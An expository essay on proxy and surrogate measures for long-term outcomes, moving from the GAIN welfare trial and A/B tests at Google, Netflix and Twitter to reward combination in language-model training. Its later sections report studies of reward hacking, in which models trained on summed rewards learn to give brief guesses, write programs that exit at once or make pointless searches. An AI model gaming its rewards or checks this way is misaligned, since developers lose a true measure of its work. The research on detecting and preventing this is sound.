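Athey and colleagues tested the method on Greater Avenues for Independence (GAIN), a Californian programme of the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside, the research organisation MDRC randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the average quarterly employment rate by 6.4 percentage points and average quarterly earnings by $249. Athey and colleagues set aside the later Riverside data and built an index from the records of 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego. They wanted to know how many quarters of early data on jobs, earnings and welfare payments they needed to recover the nine-year effects.

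The table gives the results for employment, in percentage points. The second column shows the estimate if the average effect so far continues. The last column shows how much the programme still adds to nine-year employment among people with the same surrogates and background, which should be zero if surrogacy holds.

| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far | Surrogate index (standard error) | Effect the surrogates miss |
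|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 (0.3) | 5.2 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 (0.4) | 2.4 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 (0.6) | 0.4 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 (0.7) | −0.4 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 (0.9) | −0.5 |
| Actual nine-year effect | | 6.4 (1.2) | |

With six quarters of data, the index comes within 0.3 points of the actual nine-year average effect. The average effect over those six quarters is almost twice as large as the nine-year average, because the programme's benefit faded. The index was also close for earnings, with an estimate of $239. Part of this accuracy is automatic, since the nine-year average includes the first six quarters, which account for about 2 of the 6.4 points. Most of the estimate is still a real forecast. For the remaining 30 quarters, the index implies an average effect of 5.0 points, and the actual figure was 5.3.

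The standard error measures how far an estimate would typically vary by chance. It is half as large for the six-quarter index as for the direct nine-year estimate, although Athey and colleagues report a 35% reduction in their abstract. The index is more precise because it ignores chance events in later years, such as a factory closing in year seven. But a precise estimate can still be wrong if it rests on a false assumption. With one quarter of data, the index has the smallest standard error in the table but misses more than four fifths of the effect.

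Athey and colleagues find that six quarters of data are enough and three are not by comparing the estimates with the nine-year result, which somebody with only the early data could not have done. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a public library of indices that have matched long-term results in past experiments, so that an index for the next job programme would at least have a record in similar programmes. Without the surrogacy assumption, the six-quarter data are compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points, so they do not show whether the programme helped.

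Comparability failed a direct test. People in Riverside worked 1.1 points less over the nine years than people elsewhere with the same background and the same six quarters of surrogates. An index built from the other sites therefore predicts too much work for people in Riverside. The forecast may still have been accurate because an error that is the same for everybody raises both groups' predictions equally and cancels when researchers subtract one from the other. It would not cancel if it grew with early employment.

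*Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (2026) returns to the GAIN data and gives some support for using several kinds of outcome. An index built from past employment came closer to the true effect when the surrogates covered 32 quarters instead of 16, and closer still when they also included earnings and welfare payments. Simply projecting the average effect forwards gave a misleading answer even with 32 quarters of data.

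### When a treatment takes another path

The method fails when a treatment affects the long-term outcome in ways the surrogates do not record. Athey and colleagues mention that smaller classes may improve non-cognitive skills, which test scores capture only in part. If such skills added $300 a year to the pupils' earnings in the invented example, the true effect would be $1,000 a year, but the index would still give $700. If a school instead raised scores by the same amounts through constant drilling, and the pupils' resulting dislike of learning lowered their later earnings by $900 a year, the index would again give $700, but the true effect would be a loss of $200. Statisticians call this reversal of sign the surrogate paradox.

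Adding surrogates can close some of these paths. Athey and colleagues argue that if education raises wages through mathematical, language and social skills, an index should include measures of all three. Using two noisy measures of one skill, such as a written and an oral exam, also leaves less bias than using either alone.

A hidden common cause can bias the index in another way. Able people tend to earn more both early and late, so early earnings predict later earnings more strongly than they affect them, and the index gives early earnings too much weight. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) attributes the standard index's poor estimates for Job Corps to this problem. Job Corps is a US training programme for disadvantaged young people, and a large randomised trial had measured its long-term effects. The standard index substantially underestimated the effects on earnings and employment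 in the fourth year, and adding background variables informative about ability did not improve the estimates.

Participants in Job Corps spent time in training instead of working, so their early earnings fell. A model fitted to data in which low earnings reflect low ability will predict low later earnings for them. Putting too much weight on early earnings is probably not the whole explanation for this error, though. If the programme only lowered early earnings, and low early earnings never helped anybody later, then even correct weights would predict a loss. The later gain must have come through something the early outcomes did not show, most likely the skills that participants were learning. In Riverside, staff encouraged people to take any job they could find, so early employment was a better guide to the programme's effect.

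### Learning the weights from past A/B tests

Online companies have more experiments to learn from than governments do. They call a randomised comparison of two versions of a product an A/B test. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Platforms with over 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 tests a year. Most of these tests last no more than a few weeks, but the companies care about results over quarters or years.

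Companies run so many tests that they can choose weights by looking at which early effects went with which late effects across past experiments. The surrogate index usually relies instead on correlations between people's early and late outcomes, which can mislead when a hidden common cause drives both. For example, somebody with a lot of free time uses a website heavily this month and next year, whatever the company does. In a 21-month experiment on advertising at the music service Pandora, which Sigerson and colleagues cite, a range of non-experimental methods often gave biased estimates of long-term effects, sometimes with the wrong sign.

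Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, developed a method for this at Google. They define the quality of a proxy as the correlation, across experiments, between the effect that a test measures on the proxy and the true effect on the long-term outcome:

$$\text{quality} = \frac{\mathrm{corr}(\Delta^N, \Delta^P)}{\sqrt{1 + \Xi/\mathrm{Var}(\Delta^P)}}$$

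$\Delta^N$ is the true effect on the long-term outcome (the "north star"), and $\Delta^P$ is the true effect on the proxy. The numerator measures how well the two agree. In the denominator, $\Xi$ is the variance of the measurement noise in one test, and $\mathrm{Var}(\Delta^P)$ is the variance of the true effects on the proxy across tests. A proxy is sensitive if product changes move it a lot compared with the noise.

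These two properties often conflict, and the best proxy then depends on the size of the experiment. In an invented example, a test with a million users has two possible proxies. Return visits have a correlation of 0.9 with the long-term outcome, but their noise variance is 8 times the variance of the true effects, so their quality is 0.9/√9 = 0.30. Clicks have a correlation of 0.5 and a noise ratio of 0.56, which makes them the better proxy, with a quality of 0.40. With ten million users, the noise variance falls to a tenth, and return visits become the better proxy, with a quality of 0.67 compared with 0.49 for clicks.

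For several proxies, the method looks for non-negative weights that sum to one and maximise the quality of the combination. Tripuraneni and colleagues show that this is the same problem as choosing an investment portfolio with the best ratio of return to risk. The method does not give large weights to two proxies that largely duplicate each other, just as a sensible investor avoids putting everything into two shares that rise and fall together.

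Past tests can make a proxy look better than it is. If chance puts slightly keener users into one group, that group will show more clicks and more long-term visits even when the product change did nothing. Many proxies in the Google data had a correlation of about 0.6 with the long-term outcome from such noise alone. Tripuraneni and colleagues fitted a statistical model that separates this shared noise from the variation in true effects. Sigerson and colleagues describe a simpler method that splits each test's users at random and compares the effect on the proxy in one half with the effect on the long-term outcome in the other.

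Tripuraneni and colleagues applied the method to 307 A/B tests of a recommendation system, using three proxies hand-picked by experts. They learned the weights on three quarters of the tests and checked them on the remaining quarter, rotating which quarter was held out. Sensitivity in the table is the share of tests in which a measure moved significantly. The proxy score takes the number of tests in which the measure and the long-term outcome both moved significantly in the same direction, subtracts the number in which they moved in opposite directions, and divides the result by the number in which the long-term outcome moved.

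| Measure | Sensitivity | Proxy score | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| New combination | 0.181 | 0.666 | 0.302 |
| Older combination with fixed weights | 0.182 | 0.611 | 0.279 |
| Proxy 1 alone | 0.062 | 0.611 | 0.174 |
| Proxy 2 alone | 0.368 | 0.222 | 0.258 |
| Proxy 3 alone | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.030 |

The new combination agrees with the long-term outcome slightly better than proxy 1 does and produces a clear result almost three times as often. Most of that gain comes from combining proxies in the first place, since the older method with fixed weights is nearly as good. Experts had thought proxy 3 reasonable, but when Tripuraneni and colleagues calculated weights on the whole collection, it added nothing because a mixture of the other two did better.

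A quality of 0.302 is still low. The paper's formula implies that the measured effect on the combination has the same sign as the true long-term effect in about 60% of tests, compared with 58% for proxy 2 alone and 50% for a coin toss. The formula assumes that effects follow bell curves around zero. Many of the wrong signs will come from changes with small effects, so the sign should be right more often when effects are large. The results have no margins of error, and they show agreement with past tests, not that the company made better decisions afterwards.

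*Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes a similar approach at Netflix, which built a new proxy as a weighted sum of several metrics. The company used 123 past tests to compare the long-term returns of launching products by the new proxy and by the old one. The new proxy did better in this comparison, and Netflix has since calculated it for 257 tests.

### Is one early measure enough?

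Workshop participants broadly agreed that it is often hard to improve on the simplest proxy, an early measurement of the long-term outcome itself. For example, a company that wants people to visit more next year can count how often they visit this week. Their view is a serious challenge to joint targets because they have many experiments and a strong incentive to find something better.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, give evidence for the surrogate index from Netflix. Across 1,098 versions in 200 tests, they predicted day-63 effects from the same outcome during the first 14 days. The predictions led to the same statistical conclusion as the real day-63 results about 95% of the time. That figure overstates how useful the predictions are, because most changes to a mature product have no detectable effect.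 If a tenth of versions deserved a launch, a rule that never launched anything would be right 90% of the time. The early data identified 79% of the versions that the day-63 results would have supported by one count and 65% by another, so a better proxy could find some of the rest.

Sigerson and colleagues list situations in which early measurements work badly. People book holidays too rarely for a short test to record many bookings, so a travel site needs other signs of intent. A radical new product may have effects that develop slowly. Extra charges can raise revenue this month but drive customers away later. A joint measure is most justified when it adds information that the early measurement cannot contain, such as evidence that customers are annoyed.

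### Feeds with more than engagement in their target

A social media feed is a harder test because a ranking algorithm selects posts for each user, so the target shapes everything the user sees. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm already used a joint target in the sense of prediction combination. It combined predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including retweets, replies and lingering on a tweet for two minutes. But all ten were things people did on the site, so the target did not include whether they were glad to have seen a tweet.

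Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, studied which tweets Twitter's algorithm selected. In February 2023, they recruited 806 US Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets in each user's algorithmic feed and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users rated all the tweets in random order. Because the researchers did not randomly assign users to different feeds, the study measures the tweets and users' immediate reactions, not the effects of using a feed over time. The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the latest ones, in standard deviations.

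| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader's opinion of their own side | +0.08 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
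| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed bell curves, a random tweet chosen by the algorithm would be angrier than a random one from the chronological selection about 63% of the time, but readers would prefer it only 52% of the time. For political tweets, readers preferred the chronological selection. Twitter's own randomised tests had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the site. Time spent was therefore a poor sign that people valued the political tweets, and combining ten measures of engagement had not solved this problem.

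Milli and colleagues then simulated an alternative by taking the roughly twenty tweets each user had rated and keeping the ten the user most wanted to see. This selection contained less anger and less partisanship than the algorithm's, but it was less partisan almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other political side. A feed built from stated preferences could therefore please its users more and still show them fewer opposing views. The selection also cut hostility towards the reader's own side while leaving hostility towards opponents about the same. Readers' opinions of the two sides after reading did not differ significantly between this selection and the algorithm's.

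Milli and colleagues also tried selecting tweets by stated preference and breaking ties in favour of those without hostility towards political opponents. This greatly reduced such hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side. Users could answer only "yes", "indifferent" or "no" about each tweet, so ties must have been common, and the second outcome probably had more influence than a tie-break usually does. All of these selections came from about twenty tweets per user, half of which the engagement algorithm had already picked. A platform that searched millions of posts for ones that users say they want might get quite different results.

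The audit also doesn't establish whether the effects last. Milli and colleagues cite a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram, published in 2023, which found that changing the ranking algorithm had no significant effect on how people felt about political opponents over periods of up to three months. The audit's participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

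Sigerson and colleagues collect several longer randomised tests in which platforms changed the ranking target itself. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed without some of its quality terms, most importantly the penalties for clickbait and for pages that exist mainly to show adverts. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than everybody else. YouTube made the opposite change, lowering the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above the comparison group's after three months.

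In both cases a joint target of engagement and quality eventually produced more engagement than targeting engagement alone, but the companies would have rejected it after a typical two-week test. Facebook also found that sending people only relevant notifications at first reduced the time they spent, then increased it after a year. These are strong tests because the companies assigned users at random and waited for the long-term results. However, participants in the workshop thought that published reports exaggerate how common such reversals are, because surprising results attract attention. Most regarded them as rare, with changes to content quality among the exceptions. All three results also concern activity, which is a business outcome, and none shows that people were happier or better informed.

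### Judging a change and maximising a measure

A company can use a joint measure to decide whether to launch a new feature, by comparing the measure in the treatment and control groups. It can also give the measure to an algorithm as its target, so that the algorithm selects posts, videos or adverts to raise it. Almost all the evidence for surrogate indices and learned proxies concerns the first use.

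A measure that works well for evaluating changes may fail as a target, because it was tested on changes that people made for reasons other than raising it. Athey and colleagues give the example of adverts. If a company has mostly run informative adverts, clicks go with purchases, since people interested in the product do both. An algorithm that maximises clicks will find clickbait, which raises clicks without making anybody want the product. They suggest adding time spent on the shop's website, because a person who was tricked into clicking will usually leave. The two measures together work reasonably well for evaluating adverts that humans write. But an algorithm that can vary the adverts and the website freely might discover pages that are confusing to navigate, which would raise both measures without increasing sales. Each measure the company adds rules out some tricks, but the algorithm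 can still search for others.

The same failure can occur without any such algorithm, as in an example presented at the workshop. Suppose engagement on day 7 has predicted engagement on day 60 in past tests because better content raised both. A team could raise day 7 engagement by sending every user a notification every seven days. The company could then no longer use the historical relationship to predict engagement on day 60, and the long-term effect could be negative if the notifications annoy people. Sigerson and colleagues call this "metric gaming".

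The method of Tripuraneni and colleagues has the same limit because it assumes that the next experiment is a random draw from the same population as the past ones. This is reasonable while engineers pursue a mixture of ideas, but less so once they learn which ideas raise the combined proxy. A company that launches the winners of thousands of tests a year is also optimising the proxy, though more slowly than an algorithm would. Most participants in the workshop also thought an index works well only for the kind of experiment that produced it, so one learned from notification tests could give misleading results in a ranking test, and one learned from old notification tests could go out of date.

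To validate a joint measure as a target, a company would have to let a system maximise it for some randomly chosen users, keep the old system for the others, and compare an outcome that is not part of the measure. The Facebook and YouTube experiments come close to this because they added quality terms to a working ranking system or removed them. Milli and colleagues' simulation does not, because it reranked existing tweets and gave nobody a reason to write different ones. Once a platform rewards posts that users say they want to see, authors will learn to write posts that get that answer, so the comparison would have to run long enough to capture this change.

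## Training experiments with language models: one reward against several

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning let an algorithm maximise a joint target for hundreds or thousands of steps, which most tests on online platforms do not do. They can then check the trained model on new problems with known answers. In some of these experiments a second reward reduces how much the model exploits the first, but in others it ruins a model that would have done well with only one reward.

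### How a reward steers a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each at random according to probabilities it computes. In reinforcement learning, the model's actions are its answers to prompts, and each answer receives a reward. Training can only reinforce answers the model already produces at least sometimes.

The reward can come from several places. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, distinguish human feedback, AI feedback and verifiable rewards. With human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. With AI feedback, another language model makes the comparisons. Verifiable rewards come from a program, such as a checker that compares the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution.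 With human feedback, developers usually also penalise the model for drifting from where it started:

$$\max_{\pi}\ E\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the probabilities of the model $\pi$ have moved from those of the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty.

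Many of the experiments below use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, often eight, and the algorithm compares each reward $r_i$ with the group's average $\bar r$, in units of the group's standard deviation $s_r$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s_r}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$, called the advantage, more probable and those with a negative one less probable. If all eight answers earn the same reward, the prompt has no effect on the model. With several rewards, developers usually add them up for each answer before comparing the answers, which is label combination applied to rewards.

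### One reward pushed too far

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens when a language model is optimised too strongly against a learned reward. Asking people to rate every answer would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of human judgment and trained smaller proxy reward models on its ratings. As they optimised a language model against a proxy, the proxy's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. This curve became the standard illustration of over-optimisation. Because the large model only stood in for people, the curve does not show when people would have become less satisfied.

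In 2023, two groups of researchers replaced the single proxy with an ensemble of several reward models and used the average or the minimum of their scores. According to the summary in *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026), ensembles reduce exploitation but do not eliminate it, because their members share systematic errors. If every reward model overrates long answers, for example, padded answers will still score too high under either rule. A more ambitious remedy is to add a reward for something the original reward ignores.

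### A second reward for what the first one ignores

Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, compared one reward with several in image generators rather than language models. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. One of their rewards, GenEval, checks whether the picture contains what the prompt asked for, in the right arrangement. Models trained on GenEval alone drew the requested objects but often left out the background. When they added HPS, a reward model trained on people's preferences between pictures, the models still drew the requested objects and the scenes became richer.

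The second reward made the exploitation milder and delayed it, but did not end it. Liang and colleagues write that shortcuts can still take over if training runs long enough, and they recommend stopping early. They show example pictures as evidence but do not count how many were defective. They also observed that a penalty for drifting from the starting model slowed the growth of the reward, but runs with and without it looked similarly distorted once they reached the same reward. A second reward might also work partly by slowing training, and comparing runs at equal GenEval scores would help show how much.

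Training on several rewards at once also slowed progress on each one. Liang and colleagues trained a larger generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, for 300 iterations with equal weights on GenEval, HPS and CLIP, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt.

| Score after training | That reward alone | All three rewards |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.976 | 0.924 |
| HPS | 0.364 | 0.313 |
| CLIP | 0.303 | 0.277 |

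Liang and colleagues attribute the lower scores to partial conflict between the rewards. The three-reward run also split each iteration equally among three sets of prompts, so some of the gap may reflect less training on each kind of prompt. With GRPO instead of their own method, the GenEval score fell further, from 0.962 to 0.771.

### Why the easier reward can win

A joint target can do much more damage when one reward is far easier to earn than another. In an invented example, model A answers correctly 70% of the time and briefly 20% of the time, while model B answers correctly 30% of the time and briefly 95% of the time. The table gives their average rewards under three rules, assuming that correctness and brevity are independent within each model.

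| Reward | Model A | Model B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point for correct, one for brief | 0.90 | 1.25 | B |
| One point only if correct and brief | 0.14 | 0.29 | B |
| One point for correct, one more if also brief | 0.84 | 0.59 | A |

Under the plain sum, B's gain in brevity outweighs its loss in correctness. The second rule gives nothing for a correct answer that is long, and most of A's correct answers are long. Only the third rule, which counts brevity only when the answer is correct, ranks A higher. This ranking holds even if correctness and brevity are not independent. A would score at least 0.70, even if none of its brief answers were correct, and B would score at most 0.60, even if all of its correct answers were brief.

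The third rule is also less sensitive to the weight on brevity. Under the plain sum, B scores higher whenever a point for brevity is worth more than 0.53 points for correctness. Under the third rule, assuming independence, the threshold is about 2.8 points.

Training on a sum of rewards can, over many small steps, produce a model with a higher total reward but lower accuracy. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) recorded this during training on maths problems in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*. They summed three rewards, each between 0 and 1, for a correct answer, the required format and a suitable length. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length rewards together gained about 0.70, which more than offset the loss of about 0.17 in accuracy.

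Yuan and colleagues explain the collapse in two stages. First, when rewards are added together, the total doesn't show which ones an answer earned. A wrong answer with the right format and length scores 2, while a correct answer with neither scores 1. An answer that meets all three criteria scores 3, but a model can learn format and length well before it learns to solve the problems. In the second stage, short, well-formatted guesses make up most of each group. The algorithm then has few correct answers to reinforce, so the model has trouble recovering.

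Here the reward that the model can earn most often dominates. This is the opposite of the label dictatorship found in ranking, where the rarer label dominated.

### A theorem about symmetric rules

Li and colleagues prove that this drift is inevitable in a simple model. The model has one prompt and three possible behaviours, each with fixed chances of earning the primary reward (here, correctness) and the auxiliary one (brevity). A rule is symmetric if swapping the two rewards leaves the score unchanged. Under a symmetric rule, such as a plain sum, a correct but long answer scores the same as a brief but wrong one.

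| Behaviour | Correct and brief | Correct only | Brief only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess briefly | $\eta$ | 0 | $1-\eta$ | 0 |
| Try to solve | $\eta$ | $(1-\eta)\rho$ | 0 | $(1-\eta)(1-\rho)$ |
| Do neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The number $\eta$ is the chance that an answer earns both rewards, and $\rho$ is the chance that an attempt to solve the problem succeeds in the remaining cases. Both behaviours earn the two rewards together equally often. Otherwise a brief guess always earns one reward, while an attempt to solve earns one only with probability $\rho$. If $f$ is the combined reward, the guess has an average advantage in reward of

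$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,\big[f(\text{one reward}) - f(\text{none})\big]$$

This is positive whenever $\eta$ and $\rho$ are both below 1. Li and colleagues prove that, in that case, the average GRPO update drives the probability of guessing to 1 from any starting probabilities, as long as the rule gives a higher score for one reward than for none, and at least as high a score for both as for one.

For example, if $\eta$ is 0.1, $\rho$ is 0.9 and the rewards are simply added, guessing earns 1.10 on average and solving earns 1.01. Li and colleagues simulated a model that starts out solving 45% of the time, guessing 5% and doing neither 50%. At first solving becomes more common, because it earns more reward than doing neither. Once the model rarely does neither, guessing slowly takes over, reaching 99% after 10,235 updates. If the goal gives correctness a weight of 0.9 and brevity a weight of 0.1,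 a model that always solves scores 0.83 and one that always guesses scores 0.19.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on the goal. If the developers care only about correctness, it is a failure whenever $\rho$ is above zero. If they also value brevity, it is a failure when $\rho$ times the value of correctness exceeds the value of brevity. If they value the two equally, guessing is the better behaviour in this model. Li and colleagues write that aggregation itself causes the failure, and that this can happen even when the rewards are legitimate. One could equally say that the plain sum misstates the goal, because few people who add a brevity reward think a short wrong answer is worth as much as a long right one.

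The model also leaves out learning in the ordinary sense, because it keeps the chances $\eta$ and $\rho$ fixed. Real training is supposed to make a language model better at solving problems, and perhaps at solving them briefly. With $\rho$ at 0.5 and $\eta$ at 0.8, the takeover took about a million updates in one simulation, far more than any training run described here.

### Correct answers and short ones

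Li and colleagues tested the prediction on language models from the Qwen and Llama families. In their main experiment, they trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small model with 1.7 billion parameters, on hard maths problems. An answer earned the primary reward if its final result was correct and the auxiliary reward if it had fewer than 200 tokens. All runs used the same data and training budget and differed only in how they used the rewards. The second column of the table gives the share of new problems that a model solved at least once in four attempts.

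| Reward in training | Solved in four attempts | Average length in tokens | Answers both correct and brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.140 | 479 | 0.006 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 328 | 0.043 |
| Plain sum | 0.138 | 9 | 0.119 |
| 0.9 correctness, 0.1 brevity | 0.202 | 40 | 0.154 |
| Only if correct and brief | 0.142 | 9 | 0.125 |
| Correctness, more if also brief | 0.453 | 220 | 0.164 |

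With the plain sum, the model stopped working through the problems and wrote only a final answer in the required format, and all the gain from correctness training was lost. Asked for the remainder when 46 to the power of 925 is divided by 21, the model trained on correctness wrote 205 tokens and reached the right answer, 4, while the model trained on the sum wrote 8 tokens and answered 1.

Oddly, the model trained on the plain sum did better in the last column than the model trained on correctness alone. Its bare guesses were correct and under 200 tokens 12% of the time, against 4% for the model that worked the problems out. The guessing model would be better for someone who has no use for answers of 200 tokens or more.

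The same column helps explain why the rule that rewards only answers that are both correct and brief failed. This rule takes the minimum of the two rewards, and the theorem doesn't cover it because wrong answers get no reward. Even so, a model that always guesses averages about 0.12 per answer under this rule, while one trained on correctness would average about 0.04, so training again leads to guessing. Taking the minimum protects the weakest outcome when someone is choosing among finished options, but here it removed the reward for correct long solutions, which were a step towards correct short ones.

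The pattern was similar on the larger Qwen3-4B. Training on correctness alone gave 0.634, the plain sum gave 0.220, and correctness with extra credit for brevity gave 0.581. The starting model scored 0.076, so in this case training on the plain sum was still better than no training, though worse than training on correctness alone.

Li and colleagues also tried a reward similar to brevity in training models to write code that passes a set of tests, adding an auxiliary reward for programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds. Fast and correct programs exist for these problems, yet when the two rewards were simply added together, Qwen3-1.7B solved 9.6% of the held-out problems in four attempts, compared with 32.5% when it was trained on correctness alone. When they cut the limit to 3 milliseconds, which no correct program could meet, the model solved none, and 98% of its programs stopped almost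 as soon as they started.

### Why a smaller weight is not always safe

Giving brevity less weight, as with the weights of 0.9 and 0.1 in the table, did little good, partly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Suppose the model writes eight answers to a hard problem, of which none is correct and two are brief. If brevity is worth one point, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each brief answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.43 = 1.73. If brevity is worth 0.1 points, the average and the standard deviation both shrink by a factor of ten, and the advantage is still 1.73.

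The weight works as intended only when the group contains a correct answer. If one of the other six answers is correct and earns 0.9, its advantage is 2.6, and the two brief wrong answers get −0.1. A small weight therefore keeps brevity from outweighing correctness on problems that the model can sometimes solve. On problems it never solves, the algorithm rewards brevity at full strength, which can lead the model to guess on the other problems too.

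Li and colleagues checked this by adding a deliberately absurd auxiliary reward for negative final answers. Only about 5% of the problems have a negative solution. They tried weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on Qwen3-1.7B. At every weight, the model eventually gave negative answers almost all the time and was right on 2% to 3% of attempts, compared with 31% after training on correctness alone. Smaller weights only delayed this collapse. On Qwen3-4B, a weight of 0.1 caused no collapse and the model solved 61.6% of problems in four attempts, so testing that weight on the larger model alone would not have revealed the problem.

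Li and colleagues also used a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, and another that standardises each reward separately before adding them. With equal weights, both collapsed on the maths and programming tasks, so the standard deviation is not the whole cause. The theorem covers the first variant but not the second. In simulations with separate standardisation and $\rho$ at 0.9, the takeover happened when $\eta$ was below about 0.18. Above that level, a model that already favoured solving continued to solve.

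### Paying for brevity only in correct answers

The last row of the table for Qwen3-1.7B is the remedy that Li and colleagues propose, called trust-anchored gating. It multiplies the auxiliary reward by the primary one. With $R_P$ for correctness and $R_A$ for brevity, both 0 or 1, the combined reward is

$$R = R_P\,\frac{1 + \lambda R_A}{1+\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the value they used, a wrong answer gets 0 whatever its length, a correct long answer gets 0.5, and a correct brief one gets 1. In the group of eight wrong answers, all rewards are now zero, so shorter answers have no advantage. Li and colleagues prove that this reward reverses the result in their three-behaviour model, so that solving takes over from any starting point for every positive $\lambda$, provided $\rho$ is above zero and $\eta$ is below 1.

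In the experiment, gating lowered the share of problems Qwen3-1.7B solved in four attempts by about 3 percentage points and shortened its answers by a third. For Qwen3-4B, the share fell by about 5 points and answers became 44% shorter. On the programming tasks, models trained with gating were about as accurate as those trained on correctness alone in every setting, and with the 60-millisecond reward both models' programs ran somewhat faster.

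The guarantee for every $\lambda$ assumes that guessing and solving earn both rewards equally often, which was not true in the experiment. A guessing model was correct and brief about 12% of the time. The model trained on correctness was correct about 31% of the time, but both correct and brief only about 4% of the time. At these rates, the guessing model would earn the higher average reward if $\lambda$ were above roughly 2.5. As $\lambda$ grows, the formula approaches the rule that rewards only answers that are both correct and brief, and training with that rule collapsed. Developers can therefore still set $\lambda$ too high when they use gating, although gating leaves much more room for error than a plain sum.

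Gating also requires someone to choose the primary reward. Li and colleagues propose an automatic test for cases where the choice is unclear. They train the model briefly on each reward alone, for 300 steps, and measure how far its answers move from what the starting model would have written. They choose the reward that moved the model least as the anchor, which means that credit for the other rewards depends on it. Their reasoning is that the starting model is very unlikely to take a shortcut such as writing a bare answer, so a reward that leads to one causes a large shift. On the two Qwen models, the auxiliary rewards moved the model between 2.8 and 23 times as far as correctness did, and the test picked correctness in every setting.

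The test would be less reliable with other rewards. A reward that the model never earns produces no change under GRPO, so the test would select it as the primary reward by default. Li and colleagues concede that a small shift does not guarantee agreement with the developers' goal. In their experiments, the test confirmed what everybody already knew, that correctness was primary. If the checker for the primary reward has a loophole, gating gives full credit to outputs that exploit it.

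### A search agent with five rewards

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of training runs on one or a few graphics processors, describes a similar gate. One run trained a model with 4 billion parameters to answer questions using a search tool. Accuracy alone could not distinguish an agent that looked things up from one that answered from memory, so Verma built a joint target with five parts. It added points for the overlap between the agent's answer and the reference answer, and for the share of the answer that the retrieved passages supported. It subtracted points for too many searches, repeated searches and malformed commands.

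Under a weighted sum of the five, exact matches with the reference answer on held-out questions fell from about 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9% at step 1,000. Meanwhile, the training score had risen to around 0.50, and about 88% of the answers counted as supported by the passages. These figures show accuracy dropping well before step 1302, which is roughly when Verma says reward and accuracy split. At step 1302, the run broke down as answers grew until they hit the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, and the run collapsed again at step 1416. He concludes that the shape of the reward was at fault, because the agent could earn points for good behaviour without answering correctly.

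In the repaired version, the four behavioural terms count only to the extent that the answer is correct:

$$R = F + F\,\sigma(F)\,B$$

Here $F$ is the overlap with the reference answer, from 0 to 1, $B$ is the sum of the behavioural points and penalties, and $\sigma(F) = 1/(1+e^{-F})$. The factor multiplying $B$ is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for a half-correct one and 0.73 for a perfect one. Verma reports that the exploitation stopped. He argues that a smooth gate keeps the reward differentiable, but GRPO never differentiates the reward. A likelier benefit is that partly correct answers still receive some reward, so more groups contain reward differences that the algorithm can use.

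When $F$ is zero, this gate removes the penalties along with the points, so an agent that expects to fail on a hard question can run as many searches as it likes without being penalised. Li and colleagues' formula avoids this side effect because it contains no penalties. Developers who want to discourage waste in every case would have to leave the penalties outside the gate.

When Verma trained with a single reward, answer overlap, the agent made more and more pointless searches and the run collapsed by about step 600. The version with five ungated rewards lasted longer but did worse than the gated one. Verma suggests that several rewards keep training going because they do not all stop giving useful differences at the same time. This is plausible under GRPO, where a group with equal rewards provides no training signal, but he did not test it separately. Li and colleagues' models trained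 without trouble on correctness alone, so the problem may be specific to agents that take many steps.

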